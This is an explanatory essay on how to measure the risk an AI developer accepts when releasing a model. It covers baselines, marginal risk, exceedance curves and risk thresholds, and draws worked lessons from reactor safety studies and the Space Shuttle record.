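# Measuring how much risk AI developers accept when they release new capabilities

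## What it means for a developer to accept risk at release

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train general-purpose models and decide whether to release each one. A new model can usually write better code, carry out longer tasks or provide more information about biology than the last one, and most of what people do with those abilities is useful or harmless. But some people could use them to help carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and the model itself could make a serious mistake while acting on someone's behalf. Measuring the risk of a release means estimating beforehand how likely and how severe such harms are, so that somebody can compare the estimate with a limit. Engineers have done this for reactors and aircraft for decades, but the practice is new for AI, and the worst outcomes that developers list have never occurred.

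The decision to release a model can look routine. A team tests the model, adds safeguards (training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering out such requests, restricting who gets access) and reports its findings to leadership. Under one of the company policies that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades, a leadership team then asks for more testing or safeguards, or approves the release. Some chance of harm always remains after approval. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observe in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they release a model.

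*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) treats risk as a hazard divided by the safeguards against it. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowing boat than in a liner, but no ship eliminates the risk. The paper also argues that any alternative to a nuclear reactor needs its own risk analysis, in response to critics who opposed all reactors because no analysis could list every possible accident. The analysis of the alternative would have the same gaps. Holding back an AI model also carries risks. People who would have used it to find and fix software flaws go without it, and a competitor may release something similar anyway. A developer therefore has to assess the risks of not releasing a model as well as the risks of releasing it.

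The developer collects the revenue from a release, but most of the people the release could harm are outsiders, such as patients, bank customers and people who live near the site of an attack. Many of them never use the product. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and a company that considers only its own finances will tend to accept more of it than the people who bear it would.

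### What a risk figure has to specify

The statement "this model carries a 1% risk" is useless as it stands. One per cent of what, by when, compared with what?

Kaplan and Garrick reduce risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? For an AI release, "misuse" is too vague an answer to the first question. A specialist can estimate the probability that "someone uses the model to start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people" because the description includes both the event and its severity. Koessler and colleagues want a risk limit to also specify the territory (deaths in one country, or anywhere) and the causal link between the model and the harm.

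The period matters because yearly chances accumulate. A disaster with a 0.32% chance every year has a little over a 3% chance across ten years, if the yearly chance stays the same. Exposure, the amount of use over which harm could occur, matters for a similar reason. If a model gives a lethally wrong answer once in a billion queries, it will give one about every three years at a million queries a day, and about one a day at a billion. Regulators of aircraft and reactors account for this by stating their limits per flight-hour and per plant-year.

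A risk estimate that assumes working safeguards, such as filters, also stops being true once someone finds a reliable way around them. The problem is sharper for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, using the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as an example, that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can still get around a model's refusals, and that further training by a downloader can weaken the protections again. An estimate that was sound on release day may therefore not apply to the modified versions that some users later run. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for tracking AI risk over time, concludes more generally that risk depends on more than the model itself and can change when the data, computing resources, algorithm or deployment conditions change.

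The last item is the baseline, which is the risk that would exist without the release. It causes more confusion than the other items, and using numbers makes it clearer.

### A hypothetical release

Suppose one kind of disaster would kill 100,000 people, and someone has estimated its yearly probability in three situations. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected deaths a year |
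|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 0.30% | 300 |
| After the release, without safeguards | 0.50% | 500 |
| After the release, with safeguards | 0.32% | 320 |

The expected deaths are simply the probability multiplied by 100,000.

The *baseline risk* of this disaster, before the release, is 0.30%. The *absolute risk* after the release, with safeguards on, is 0.32%. The *residual risk*, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, is also 0.32%. The *marginal risk* is the increase caused by the release, which is 0.02 percentage points, or 20 expected deaths a year. Without safeguards, the release would have added 0.20 percentage points, so the safeguards remove nine tenths of the increase but don't reduce the baseline risk.

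A developer can therefore accurately describe the same release as "a 0.32% yearly chance of 100,000 deaths" or as "an increase of 0.02 points". The second description sounds much better, but a reader who sees only that one can't tell how high the risk was before the release.

Absolute risk can also mean the chance that a disaster involves a particular model, regardless of what other tools were available. This may be well above 0.02%, because some attackers who would have succeeded with an older model will switch to the new one. Their attacks then involve the new model, even though they would have happened without it.

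### Choosing the baseline

Developers mostly work with marginal risk, for a decent reason. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence, but that a comparison can be informative even when nobody knows the absolute probabilities. For example, a laboratory can give one group of volunteers a model and another group ordinary search tools, and see which group gets further.

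However, converting a relative measurement into a number of deaths requires the absolute baseline, which is the quantity that was hard to get. In the hypothetical release, the chance rises by about a fifteenth, from 0.30% to 0.32%. If the developer has measured that ratio correctly but the true baseline is 3%, the release adds 0.20 percentage points and 200 expected deaths a year.

Historical records help in estimating risk where they exist. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step of a scenario as it would occur without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review, and then works out what language models add. This method suits crimes that people already commit, but it is less suited to an AI system escaping its operators' control, because a world without such systems has no rate of escapes to use as a baseline.

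Williams and colleagues list several baselines in use: human performance on the same task, the world at some earlier date such as 2023, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. The choice of baseline can determine how risky a release appears. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats an open-weight model's added risk as minimal if the model only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. The same model might appear to add much more risk when compared with the world in 2023.

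*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* sorts these options into pre-AI baselines, which leave modern AI out of the comparison, and post-AI baselines, which include the most risk-enabling models already available. According to the paper, developers' published policies are inconsistent about which one they use. The danger of a post-AI baseline is that small increases can add up without any report showing the total. In the hypothetical case, suppose ten successive releases each add 0.02 points, and each developer measures against the world as it stands just before its own release. Each report would show an increase of 0.02 points, but the yearly chance would rise from 0.30% to 0.50%, the same level a single release with no safeguards would have caused.

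Comparison with competitors adds a further problem. As of October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of thirteen developers with published safety frameworks referred in some way to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve little if an equally capable model is available without them. That can be right for an attacker who needs only one model that will comply. It fails for harms that grow with the number of users, such as dangerous health advice, where a second product with weak safeguards harms more people. It can also fail when someone combines two models that are each fairly harmless alone. Other industries do use marginal risk, and European transport rules require a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator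 to relax its safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

### Harm to society and harm to the company

When a company's board discusses risk, it usually means risk to the business, such as lawsuits, fines, lost customers or a damaged reputation. Koessler and colleagues separate this from risk to society, but the standards that companies borrow from do not always make the difference obvious. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two documents from international standards bodies. ISO 31000, a general guide for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can be commercial. ISO/IEC Guide 51, written for safety, defines it through the probability and severity of harm to people. One established way to set a limit is "risk-bearing capacity", the amount of risk an organisation can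 take without endangering its own stability or long-term goals. A company could stay well within that capacity and still expose the public to a great deal of risk.

Even a careful estimate of business risk cannot replace an estimate of social harm, because a company's losses can be much smaller or larger than the harm its release causes. A company cannot lose more than it has, so once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt it, a disaster ten times larger costs it nothing extra. It may also be impossible to prove that the release caused the disaster. In the hypothetical case, the release accounts for 0.02 percentage points of the 0.32% chance of a disaster in the following year. On average, the model would therefore cause only one such disaster in sixteen, and investigators may never find out whether a given disaster was that one. Conversely, a company could face ruinous claims over an attack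 to which it added little, if logs show that the attacker used its new model but an older tool would have worked too. A chatbot that insults a customer can also be an expensive embarrassment without anybody coming to harm.

### Why the average hides the disaster

The 20 expected deaths a year in the hypothetical release are an average over possible years. The release adds no deaths in 4,999 out of 5,000 of those years and 100,000 deaths in the remaining one.

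We can compare this product, Release A, with a second invented product, Release B. In any year, Release B has a 50% chance of causing 20 deaths, a 5% chance of causing 100 and a 0.5% chance of causing 1,000. Its expected deaths are 10 + 5 + 5 = 20 a year, the same as Release A's, but hardly anyone would regard the two as the same risk.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the formula "probability times consequence" on exactly this ground, since it equates a rare catastrophe with a frequent nuisance. They preferred to say that risk is probability *and* consequence, and they gave a recipe for showing both. List the scenarios in order of severity. Then start from the worst one and add up the probabilities as you move towards the mildest. Each running total is the chance of a loss at least that bad. Plotted against the size of the loss, the totals form a descending staircase, which they called the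 risk curve. Catastrophe modellers in insurance call it the exceedance curve. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), from the Casualty Actuarial Society, defines it for a yearly loss X as

EP(x) = P(X > x) = 1 − P(X ≤ x),

the probability that the loss exceeds x. For the two releases the curve looks like this, counting only the deaths that each release adds.

| Added deaths in a year | Release A | Release B |
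|---|---|---|
| More than 10 | 0.02% | 55.5% |
| More than 50 | 0.02% | 5.5% |
| More than 500 | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| More than 50,000 | 0.02% | 0% |

Release A is safer than Release B at the top of the table and more dangerous at the bottom, so a rule against frequent accidents would stop only B, and a rule against catastrophes would stop only A. The average doesn't show this difference because it is 20 for both releases.

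(The 55.5% assumes that at most one of B's three accidents happens in a given year. If they are independent and can coincide, the actuarial method multiplies the chances that each one fails to happen and subtracts the product from one: 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.995, or about 52.7%. For rare events the two methods give nearly the same answer.)

AI governance proposals still use the average. *CENTRY* defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period, and Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, propose categories based on expected harm, each with its safeguards fixed in advance. The average is practical because expected harms from different scenarios can be added together. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, calls it simple but insufficient, because it is adequate only for someone who cares about average losses and doesn't give more weight to the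 extremes. She also wants the estimate kept separate from the decision maker's preferences. An analyst who dreads catastrophes should report the curve without quietly raising the 0.02%, and the decision maker can then say openly how much worse one loss of 100,000 lives is than many small ones.

A single curve still hides uncertainty, because the 0.02% is itself a guess. If the experts think the true figure could lie anywhere from 0.002% to 0.2%, the expected deaths run from 2 to 200 a year. Kaplan and Garrick therefore proposed drawing a family of curves to show how unsure the analyst is about each point. They also added a line to the scenario list for everything nobody had thought of, and insisted on giving that line a probability too. In estimating it, analysts can always use the fact that no scenario of that type has happened yet, since it would otherwise be on the list under its own name.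 That evidence may be weak for a technology only a few years old.

A developer can assign a probability to a disaster that has never happened, if probability means a degree of confidence. Kaplan and Garrick distinguished probability in this sense from frequency, which is counted in repeated trials, to answer the objection that probability requires a record of past disasters. They defined the scale using a lottery basket with coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence a person has, before a blind draw, that the coupon will be number 632 or lower. A developer's estimate of 0.02% is likewise a measure of confidence based on what the developer knows and believes, and stating it to two decimal places does not make it well founded.

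### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

To act on an estimate, a developer needs a threshold that triggers a response. Developers and regulators have proposed three main kinds, which differ in how directly they relate to the harm.

A *compute threshold* is based on the amount of computation used to train a model, and it is easy to apply. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put the frontier at about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, with 10²⁶ beyond it. But better data and algorithms can make a model more capable without more computation, so a small model may be dangerous while a large one is benign. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends using compute at best as a first filter for choosing which models to examine.

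A *capability threshold* describes something the model can do, such as the Forum's example of giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. A model that crosses the threshold needs extra safeguards or isn't released. This kind of threshold became the most common largely because testers can check for an ability much more directly than they can estimate a probability of mass death. Ziosi and colleagues found that it was still the usual approach in 2026. But an ability shows what harm is possible and leaves out much of what makes it likely, such as who wants to cause it and what else they would need. A model poses a different risk when released to a hundred vetted laboratories than to a hundred million anonymous users, even though its capabilities are the same.

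A *risk threshold* states the limit in terms of harm. In the pattern Koessler and colleagues give, a release may add no more than a fixed number of percentage points to the chance that criminals use AI to do a given amount of economic damage. Of the three, only this one refers to what people care about, but it requires an estimate that may not exist. The Frontier Model Forum says estimation is hard because historical data is lacking, some kinds of failure are unprecedented, and it is difficult to model how a technology and a society affect each other.

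Koessler and colleagues recommend that a company first set a risk threshold, which defines how much risk is too much, and then use it to help set capability thresholds. When a particular model is ready, the company relies mainly on the capability thresholds to decide whether to release it. Koessler and colleagues recommend this because risk estimates were too unreliable to base release decisions on directly. They add that risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct role if the estimates improve.

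Using the invented figures, suppose the developer has already set a limit, by whatever method, of a 0.01 percentage point increase in the yearly chance of the 100,000-death disaster. The hypothetical model adds 0.20 points without safeguards. Safeguards that remove 90% of that increase leave 0.02 points, which is over the limit, so they would have to remove 95%. The developer then identifies the ability that accounts for most of the 0.20 points, perhaps guiding a novice through one difficult laboratory step, and makes a rule that any model with this ability needs the stronger safeguards. Testers can then check for the ability, and nobody has to estimate the probability of catastrophe again just before a release.

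The recommendation to use a risk estimate to set the release rule seems sensible even if the estimate is too weak to decide a release directly. The company makes the estimate early, when it has no finished product waiting, and outsiders can argue with a written limit in a way they cannot argue with a manager's judgement on the day. The limit also gives the capability threshold a reason, so people can see when that reason no longer holds, for instance because the number of users has grown a hundredfold. The numbers are still hard to choose. A year later, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, still found it unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate. Setting a rule this way also doesn't correct an error in the original estimate. If the true increase without safeguards is 2 points and not 0.20, the stronger safeguards let through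 0.10 points, ten times the limit, and the model will pass its capability tests exactly as before.

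## Reactors and the Space Shuttle: disaster estimates made before there was a record

A risk limit is only as reliable as the risk estimate behind it. Nobody can check the estimates for AI catastrophes, because no such catastrophe has happened. Reactors and the Space Shuttle offer a partial test of how accurate such estimates are, because in both cases engineers estimated the chance of a disaster before the first one happened.

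The first attempt to estimate reactor risk came in 1957, when Congress was preparing a law on who would pay for a reactor accident. Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a very bad accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission estimated the probability by polling experts rather than calculating it. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the experts put it at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The Commission conceded that no one would "ever know the exact magnitude" of so small a number.

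### Building a probability out of parts

By the 1970s engineers had a better method, which the US Defense Department and NASA had developed. No commercial reactor of the type the engineers were studying had melted its core, but many pumps had failed to start and many valves had stuck, in nuclear plants and elsewhere. If the engineers knew how often each part failed and which combinations of failures would melt the core, they could calculate the chance of a meltdown.

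They used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts from a mishap, such as a burst pipe, and follows it through each safety system that should respond, branching on whether that system works or fails. A *fault tree* starts from the failure of one system and traces it back to the broken parts or human mistakes that could cause it. The fault trees supply the probabilities for the branches in the event tree.

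In a toy reactor with invented numbers, a cooling pipe springs a serious leak once in 100 years. An emergency cooling system then has to start. It has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each pump fails to start one time in 100. Both pumps need the same electrical signal to start, and that signal fails 4 times in 10,000.

The fault tree for "emergency cooling fails" has two branches:

1. Both pumps fail. This takes one failure *and* the other, so the probabilities multiply: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.
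2. The signal fails: 0.0004.

Either branch is enough to stop the cooling, so an "or" joins them. When the probabilities are small, the chance that at least one branch occurs is very nearly their sum, here 0.0001 + 0.0004 = 0.0005. That figure goes into the event tree. Suppose also that the containment building around the reactor fails in one core melt out of ten.

| What happens after the leak | Calculation | Yearly probability |
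|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | 0.01 × 0.9995 | 0.009995 |
| Cooling fails, core melts, containment holds | 0.01 × 0.0005 × 0.9 | 0.0000045 |
| Cooling fails, core melts, containment fails | 0.01 × 0.0005 × 0.1 | 0.0000005 |

Adding the last two rows gives a core melt once in 200,000 years.

The pump calculation assumed that the pumps fail independently. Suppose instead that the same technician services both, and that when one fails to start, the other has a 1 in 10 chance of failing too. The chance of losing both rises tenfold, to 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the core melts about once in 71,000 years. Engineers call failures with a shared cause *common-cause failures*. Here they nearly triple the risk of a meltdown, but data on single pumps would not show this because each pump is as reliable as before.

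### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, applied this method to real plants. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed about 60 people over three years. They traced thousands of accident paths, then combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data to estimate deaths.

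The Reactor Safety Study put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000). For the 100 reactors that the US expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt somewhere in the country each year. The study predicted that most melts would kill nobody. It put the yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 or more people at one in a million across all 100 reactors. According to the executive summary, a meteorite was about as likely to kill that many.

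The Commission later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound and an advance on earlier ones. But they found the error bounds "greatly understated" and were sure that a factor of five was too small. They could not tell whether 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, because Rasmussen's team had made errors in both directions. The team had not counted operators' ability to improvise in an emergency, which raised the estimate, and had handled common-cause failures badly, which probably lowered it.

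One of the reviewers' examples shows how much an estimate could depend on a single choice. The team needed the chance that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail together. One rod fails about one time in 10,000. If the three fail independently, the chance is one in a trillion. If all three fail in 1% of the cases where one does, it is one in a million. The team took these as a lower and an upper bound, multiplied them and took the square root, which gives one in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the two bounds would have been 500 times higher.

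The reviewers were fairly relaxed about subjective probabilities. They noted that bookmakers' odds are only opinions, yet over many races the odds agree remarkably well with the results. In the same way, engineers who have worked with valves for years can make a decent guess at how often a valve sticks. Rasmussen's team used such judgements for single steps, not for the chance of a core melt as a whole. But the reviewers worried about steps where nobody had any experience, such as the rupture of the steel vessel that holds the core. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the accident-free record alone could show.

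The study was useful even to people who distrusted its totals. It found that a problem with one kind of valve contributed most to the core-melt risk in one of the two reactors examined in detail, and plants with that valve dealt with the problem. It also identified small leaks and human error as important, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator's priorities didn't reflect this. Six months after their report, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and let coolant escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

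### Counting the melted cores

Three accidents at commercial plants have melted reactor cores: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares them with about 15,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide, which gives one accident per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the rate estimated in 1975. The first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 2,000, or ten times the estimate.

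The 1975 figure was per reactor, and three reactors melted at Fukushima, so it is arguably fairer to count five cores than three accidents. Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* counts ten core melts by including research reactors, but many of those were experimental machines from the industry's early years.

| What is counted | Rate per reactor-year |
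|---|---|
| The 1975 estimate | 1 in 20,000 (range 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000) |
| Three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years | 1 in 5,000 |
| Five melted cores in the same period | 1 in 3,000 |
| The first two accidents, in 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 |
| Ten core melts, research reactors included | 1 in 1,900 |

So the worldwide rate is just inside the stated range by one count and outside it by the others. The comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen's team, who studied American water-cooled reactors, because Chernobyl had a very different Soviet design. Three accidents are also a small sample. If the true rate had been 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, there would still have been about a 4% chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. The dispute over the error bounds was never clearly settled either. The journal article *WASH-1400* (1981) reported that the electricity industry's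 research institute had concluded the bounds were perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly".

An error of a factor of four to ten is respectable for an estimate made before any such accident. Benjamin and colleagues trace Three Mile Island mainly to control-room instruments that didn't show operators what was wrong, which the study had left out, and Chernobyl to deliberate human actions that analyses of the time did not cover. If only Fukushima counts as a known kind of accident, the rate for known kinds is 1 in 15,000, close to the prediction. The parts that engineers had modelled behaved roughly as expected, but most of the extra risk came from causes they had not modelled.

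### The Shuttle

NASA designed the Shuttle with much less of this analysis. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that the agency preferred to achieve reliability through careful design, without quantitative risk analysis. In January 1986, *Challenger* broke up on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission, led by William Rogers, that investigated the disaster.

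Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight and managers at 1 in 100,000. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Engineers also disagreed among themselves about the chance of a main engine failure. The manufacturer's engineers estimated 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers 1 in 300, and an outside consultant one or two in 100.

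NASA did have a record it could have used. A range safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Excluding the early failures of new designs, Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fair for mature rockets, and perhaps a little under 1 in 100 with special care. The Shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, so the risk of a booster failure on each flight was double that. NASA officials replied that these were unmanned rockets, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

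*Challenger* was lost because hot gas escaped through a booster joint that rubber seals, called O-rings, should have closed. The seals had eroded on earlier flights. In one case the damage went a third of the way to the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to claiming a safety factor of three for a bridge with a beam cracked a third of the way through. Engineers had designed the seals not to erode at all, so any erosion meant that they didn't understand the joint. But each safe return made the next flight look safer. Many AI developers judge a new model against their previous one, and they can make the same mistake if the previous model had alarming near misses but no disaster in a year of use.

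*Columbia* broke up on re-entry in 2003, and by the programme's end in 2011 NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight had been right, and about 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been right.

The early flights were much riskier than the average. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to the Shuttle as it was at earlier dates. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the model gives a 1 in 12 chance of disaster for the first flight. A 2011 press report, reposted by the space-history site collectSPACE, gives slightly different odds of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen. By either set of figures, the engineers too had underestimated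 the early Shuttle's risk by a factor of about ten.

These are also model outputs, and the record is only a loose test of them. By the press report's figures, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, and it lost one. If those figures were right, the chance of losing one or none was about 25%.

Hamlin found that the risk hardly fell over those 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. It dropped in steps, mostly after the two accidents, and reached about 1 in 90 near the end of the program (Orr, 2015). It also went up at least once. According to Benjamin and colleagues, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank to comply with a government directive. More debris then hit the Shuttle, and the risk rose by about 80%.

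### How much the analysts didn't know

Benjamin and colleagues tried to derive a safety margin from this history. They asked how much the true early risk exceeded what a good analysis at the time would have found. For the Shuttle, they took the hindsight model and removed what the two accidents had revealed. For older rockets, they compared failure rates over time.

| Programme | Early risk as a multiple of the known risk |
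|---|---|
| Soyuz family of rockets | about 10 |
| Commercial reactors around 1975 | 4 to 10 |
| Shuttle just before *Challenger* | about 5 |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 |
| Delta rocket | about 1 |

The Soviet Union had built the first Soyuz rockets in a great hurry. Delta's engineers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. The margin an analyst needs therefore seems to depend on how new the system is and how rushed its builders are. An AI developer could apply this by requiring its risk estimate to be, say, at most a tenth of its limit. Nobody knows whether a factor of ten is enough for AI, and we would learn that from the accidents the limit is meant to prevent.

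### Limits too small to test

Aviation and nuclear regulators set risk limits far below any figure NASA achieved. American and European aircraft regulators want each failure that could destroy an airliner to have no more than about a one-in-a-billion chance of happening per flight-hour. They based this limit on the accident record, in which airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those. That gave a target of one in ten million for all systems together. The regulators then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the target by a hundred to get the limit for each.

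The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation uses two figures for the yearly chance that an accident at a nuclear site will kill a person living nearby. The upper limit for new plants is 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 1,000,000, the regulator will not normally press for further reductions. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

Nobody can demonstrate rates like these by running the system and waiting. Suppose a disaster has a probability *p* in each trial, where a trial is one flight or one reactor-year, and *n* independent trials pass without one. The chance of that happening is

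(1 − p)ⁿ.

If *p* is large, a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to rule out any *p* that would make the record less than 5% likely, so the largest value left is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, if *n* trials pass without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event's rate is about 3/*n*. Supporting a claim that a rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year therefore takes 30,000 accident-free system-years, which a hundred identical reactors would need 300 years to accumulate. One accident along the way raises the requirement to about 47,000 system-years. Supporting the aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour would take three billion flight-hours without an event.

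In 1975 the US had about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which only ruled out rates above roughly 1 in 67 per reactor-year. The estimate of 1 in 20,000 was 300 times lower, and only the fault trees supported the difference. For the Shuttle, the 24 safe flights before *Challenger* were compatible with a risk of up to about 1 in 8 per flight, so even the 1 in 12 from Hamlin's model is consistent with them.

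The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same, but developers replace AI models within months, so the record keeps restarting. Measuring exposure in queries instead of years doesn't lower the bound on annual risk. If a model answers 365 billion queries in a year without a catastrophe, the bound is about 8 in a trillion per query. Multiplied by the next year's 365 billion queries, that again gives a bound of three catastrophes a year.

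### When the analysis may be wrong

If waiting can't support a tiny probability, the case for it has to come from analysis. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out a limit to that as well. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives its probability *if the report's argument is sound*. Call the catastrophe X and the soundness of the argument A. Then

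P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the argument contains a serious flaw, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it does. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the number in the report, so the first term adds very little to the total.

A one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is flawed is a generous assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide possible flaws into three kinds: a wrong theory, a wrong model of the particular case, and a calculation error. For calculation errors, they cite hospital studies that found dosing errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though a patient's life may depend on the dose being right.

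Ord and colleagues accept that extra uncertainty could lower an ordinary risk estimate, but a figure of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Analysis can still help, because a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are wrong. Correcting for this uncertainty matters only when the reported number is tiny. It might move an estimate of 10% only to 10.001%.

Reactor makers have published figures low enough for this correction to matter. WISE International's *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from a group that campaigns against nuclear power, mentions a claim by the French company Areva of one core-damage accident per reactor in 1.6 million years. If there is a 1% chance that Areva's analysis missed something important, and in that case its reactor is no better than the historical rate of 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, the combined rate is about 1 in 380,000, four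 times the claimed rate. In a later study of five plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly warned readers to treat core-damage figures below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year with caution because of what the analyses leave out.

This argument can be pushed too far. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies it to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared could destroy the Earth. The paper suggests a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance that the collider's safety assessment is wrong, and treats that chance as most of the upper limit on the total risk. This is correct as an upper limit, but it assumes that an error in the assessment would make disaster certain, when the collider could be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. Estimating the second term requires both the chance that the assessment is wrong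 and the chance of disaster if it is, P(X | not A), which is usually harder to estimate.

### Reactors, rockets and AI models

AI developers can draw an event tree for a misuse scenario, with steps such as "the model refuses" and "the filter catches the request". Estimating the probability of each step is harder than it was for reactors, and a shortage of data is only one of the reasons.

A reactor has parts that engineers can test separately, and its design changes slowly. Even so, Rasmussen's team studied only two reactors in detail, and Lewis and colleagues criticised them for extending the results to 98 others without increasing the stated uncertainty. The team refused to apply its figure to the reactors of the year 2000, because 25 years of design changes would make the calculation invalid. Comparable changes in AI take well under a year. Rasmussen's team also expected newer plants to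 be safer, whereas a newer AI model usually has more dangerous abilities as well as better safeguards, so it is unclear whether an old estimate would be too high or too low for a new model.

Attackers make the problem worse. Suppose a model's refusal training fails on 1 in 100 dangerous requests and a separate filter misses 1 in 100. If the two failed independently, like the toy reactor's pumps, 1 request in 10,000 would get through. But a person who finds a phrasing that beats both can use it every time and tell others. This is a common-cause failure that attackers search for deliberately, as nobody does with the pumps. Even without such a phrasing, an attacker who makes 10,000 varied attempts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

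*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives this contrast less weight. It argues that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either, so the lack of objective probabilities for AI is a difference of degree, and that people have to work with rough expert judgements when a decision can't wait and doing nothing is one of the options. The paper seems right that estimates are needed, but the difference of degree still matters. The Shuttle's engineers knew of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and had eroded seals to examine. Asking an expert how likely a new model is to help start an epidemic is closer to the case that worried Lewis and colleagues most, where the judgement is about something nobody has experience with.

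For such cases, they advised giving upper and lower bounds instead of a single number, and carrying the uncertainty through every later step. For the hypothetical release, the limit of 0.01 percentage points falls inside the range of 0.002 to 0.2, so the decision stays open, but the developer now knows to work next on whichever step in the tree makes the range so wide.

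## A quantitative model of AI-assisted cybercrime

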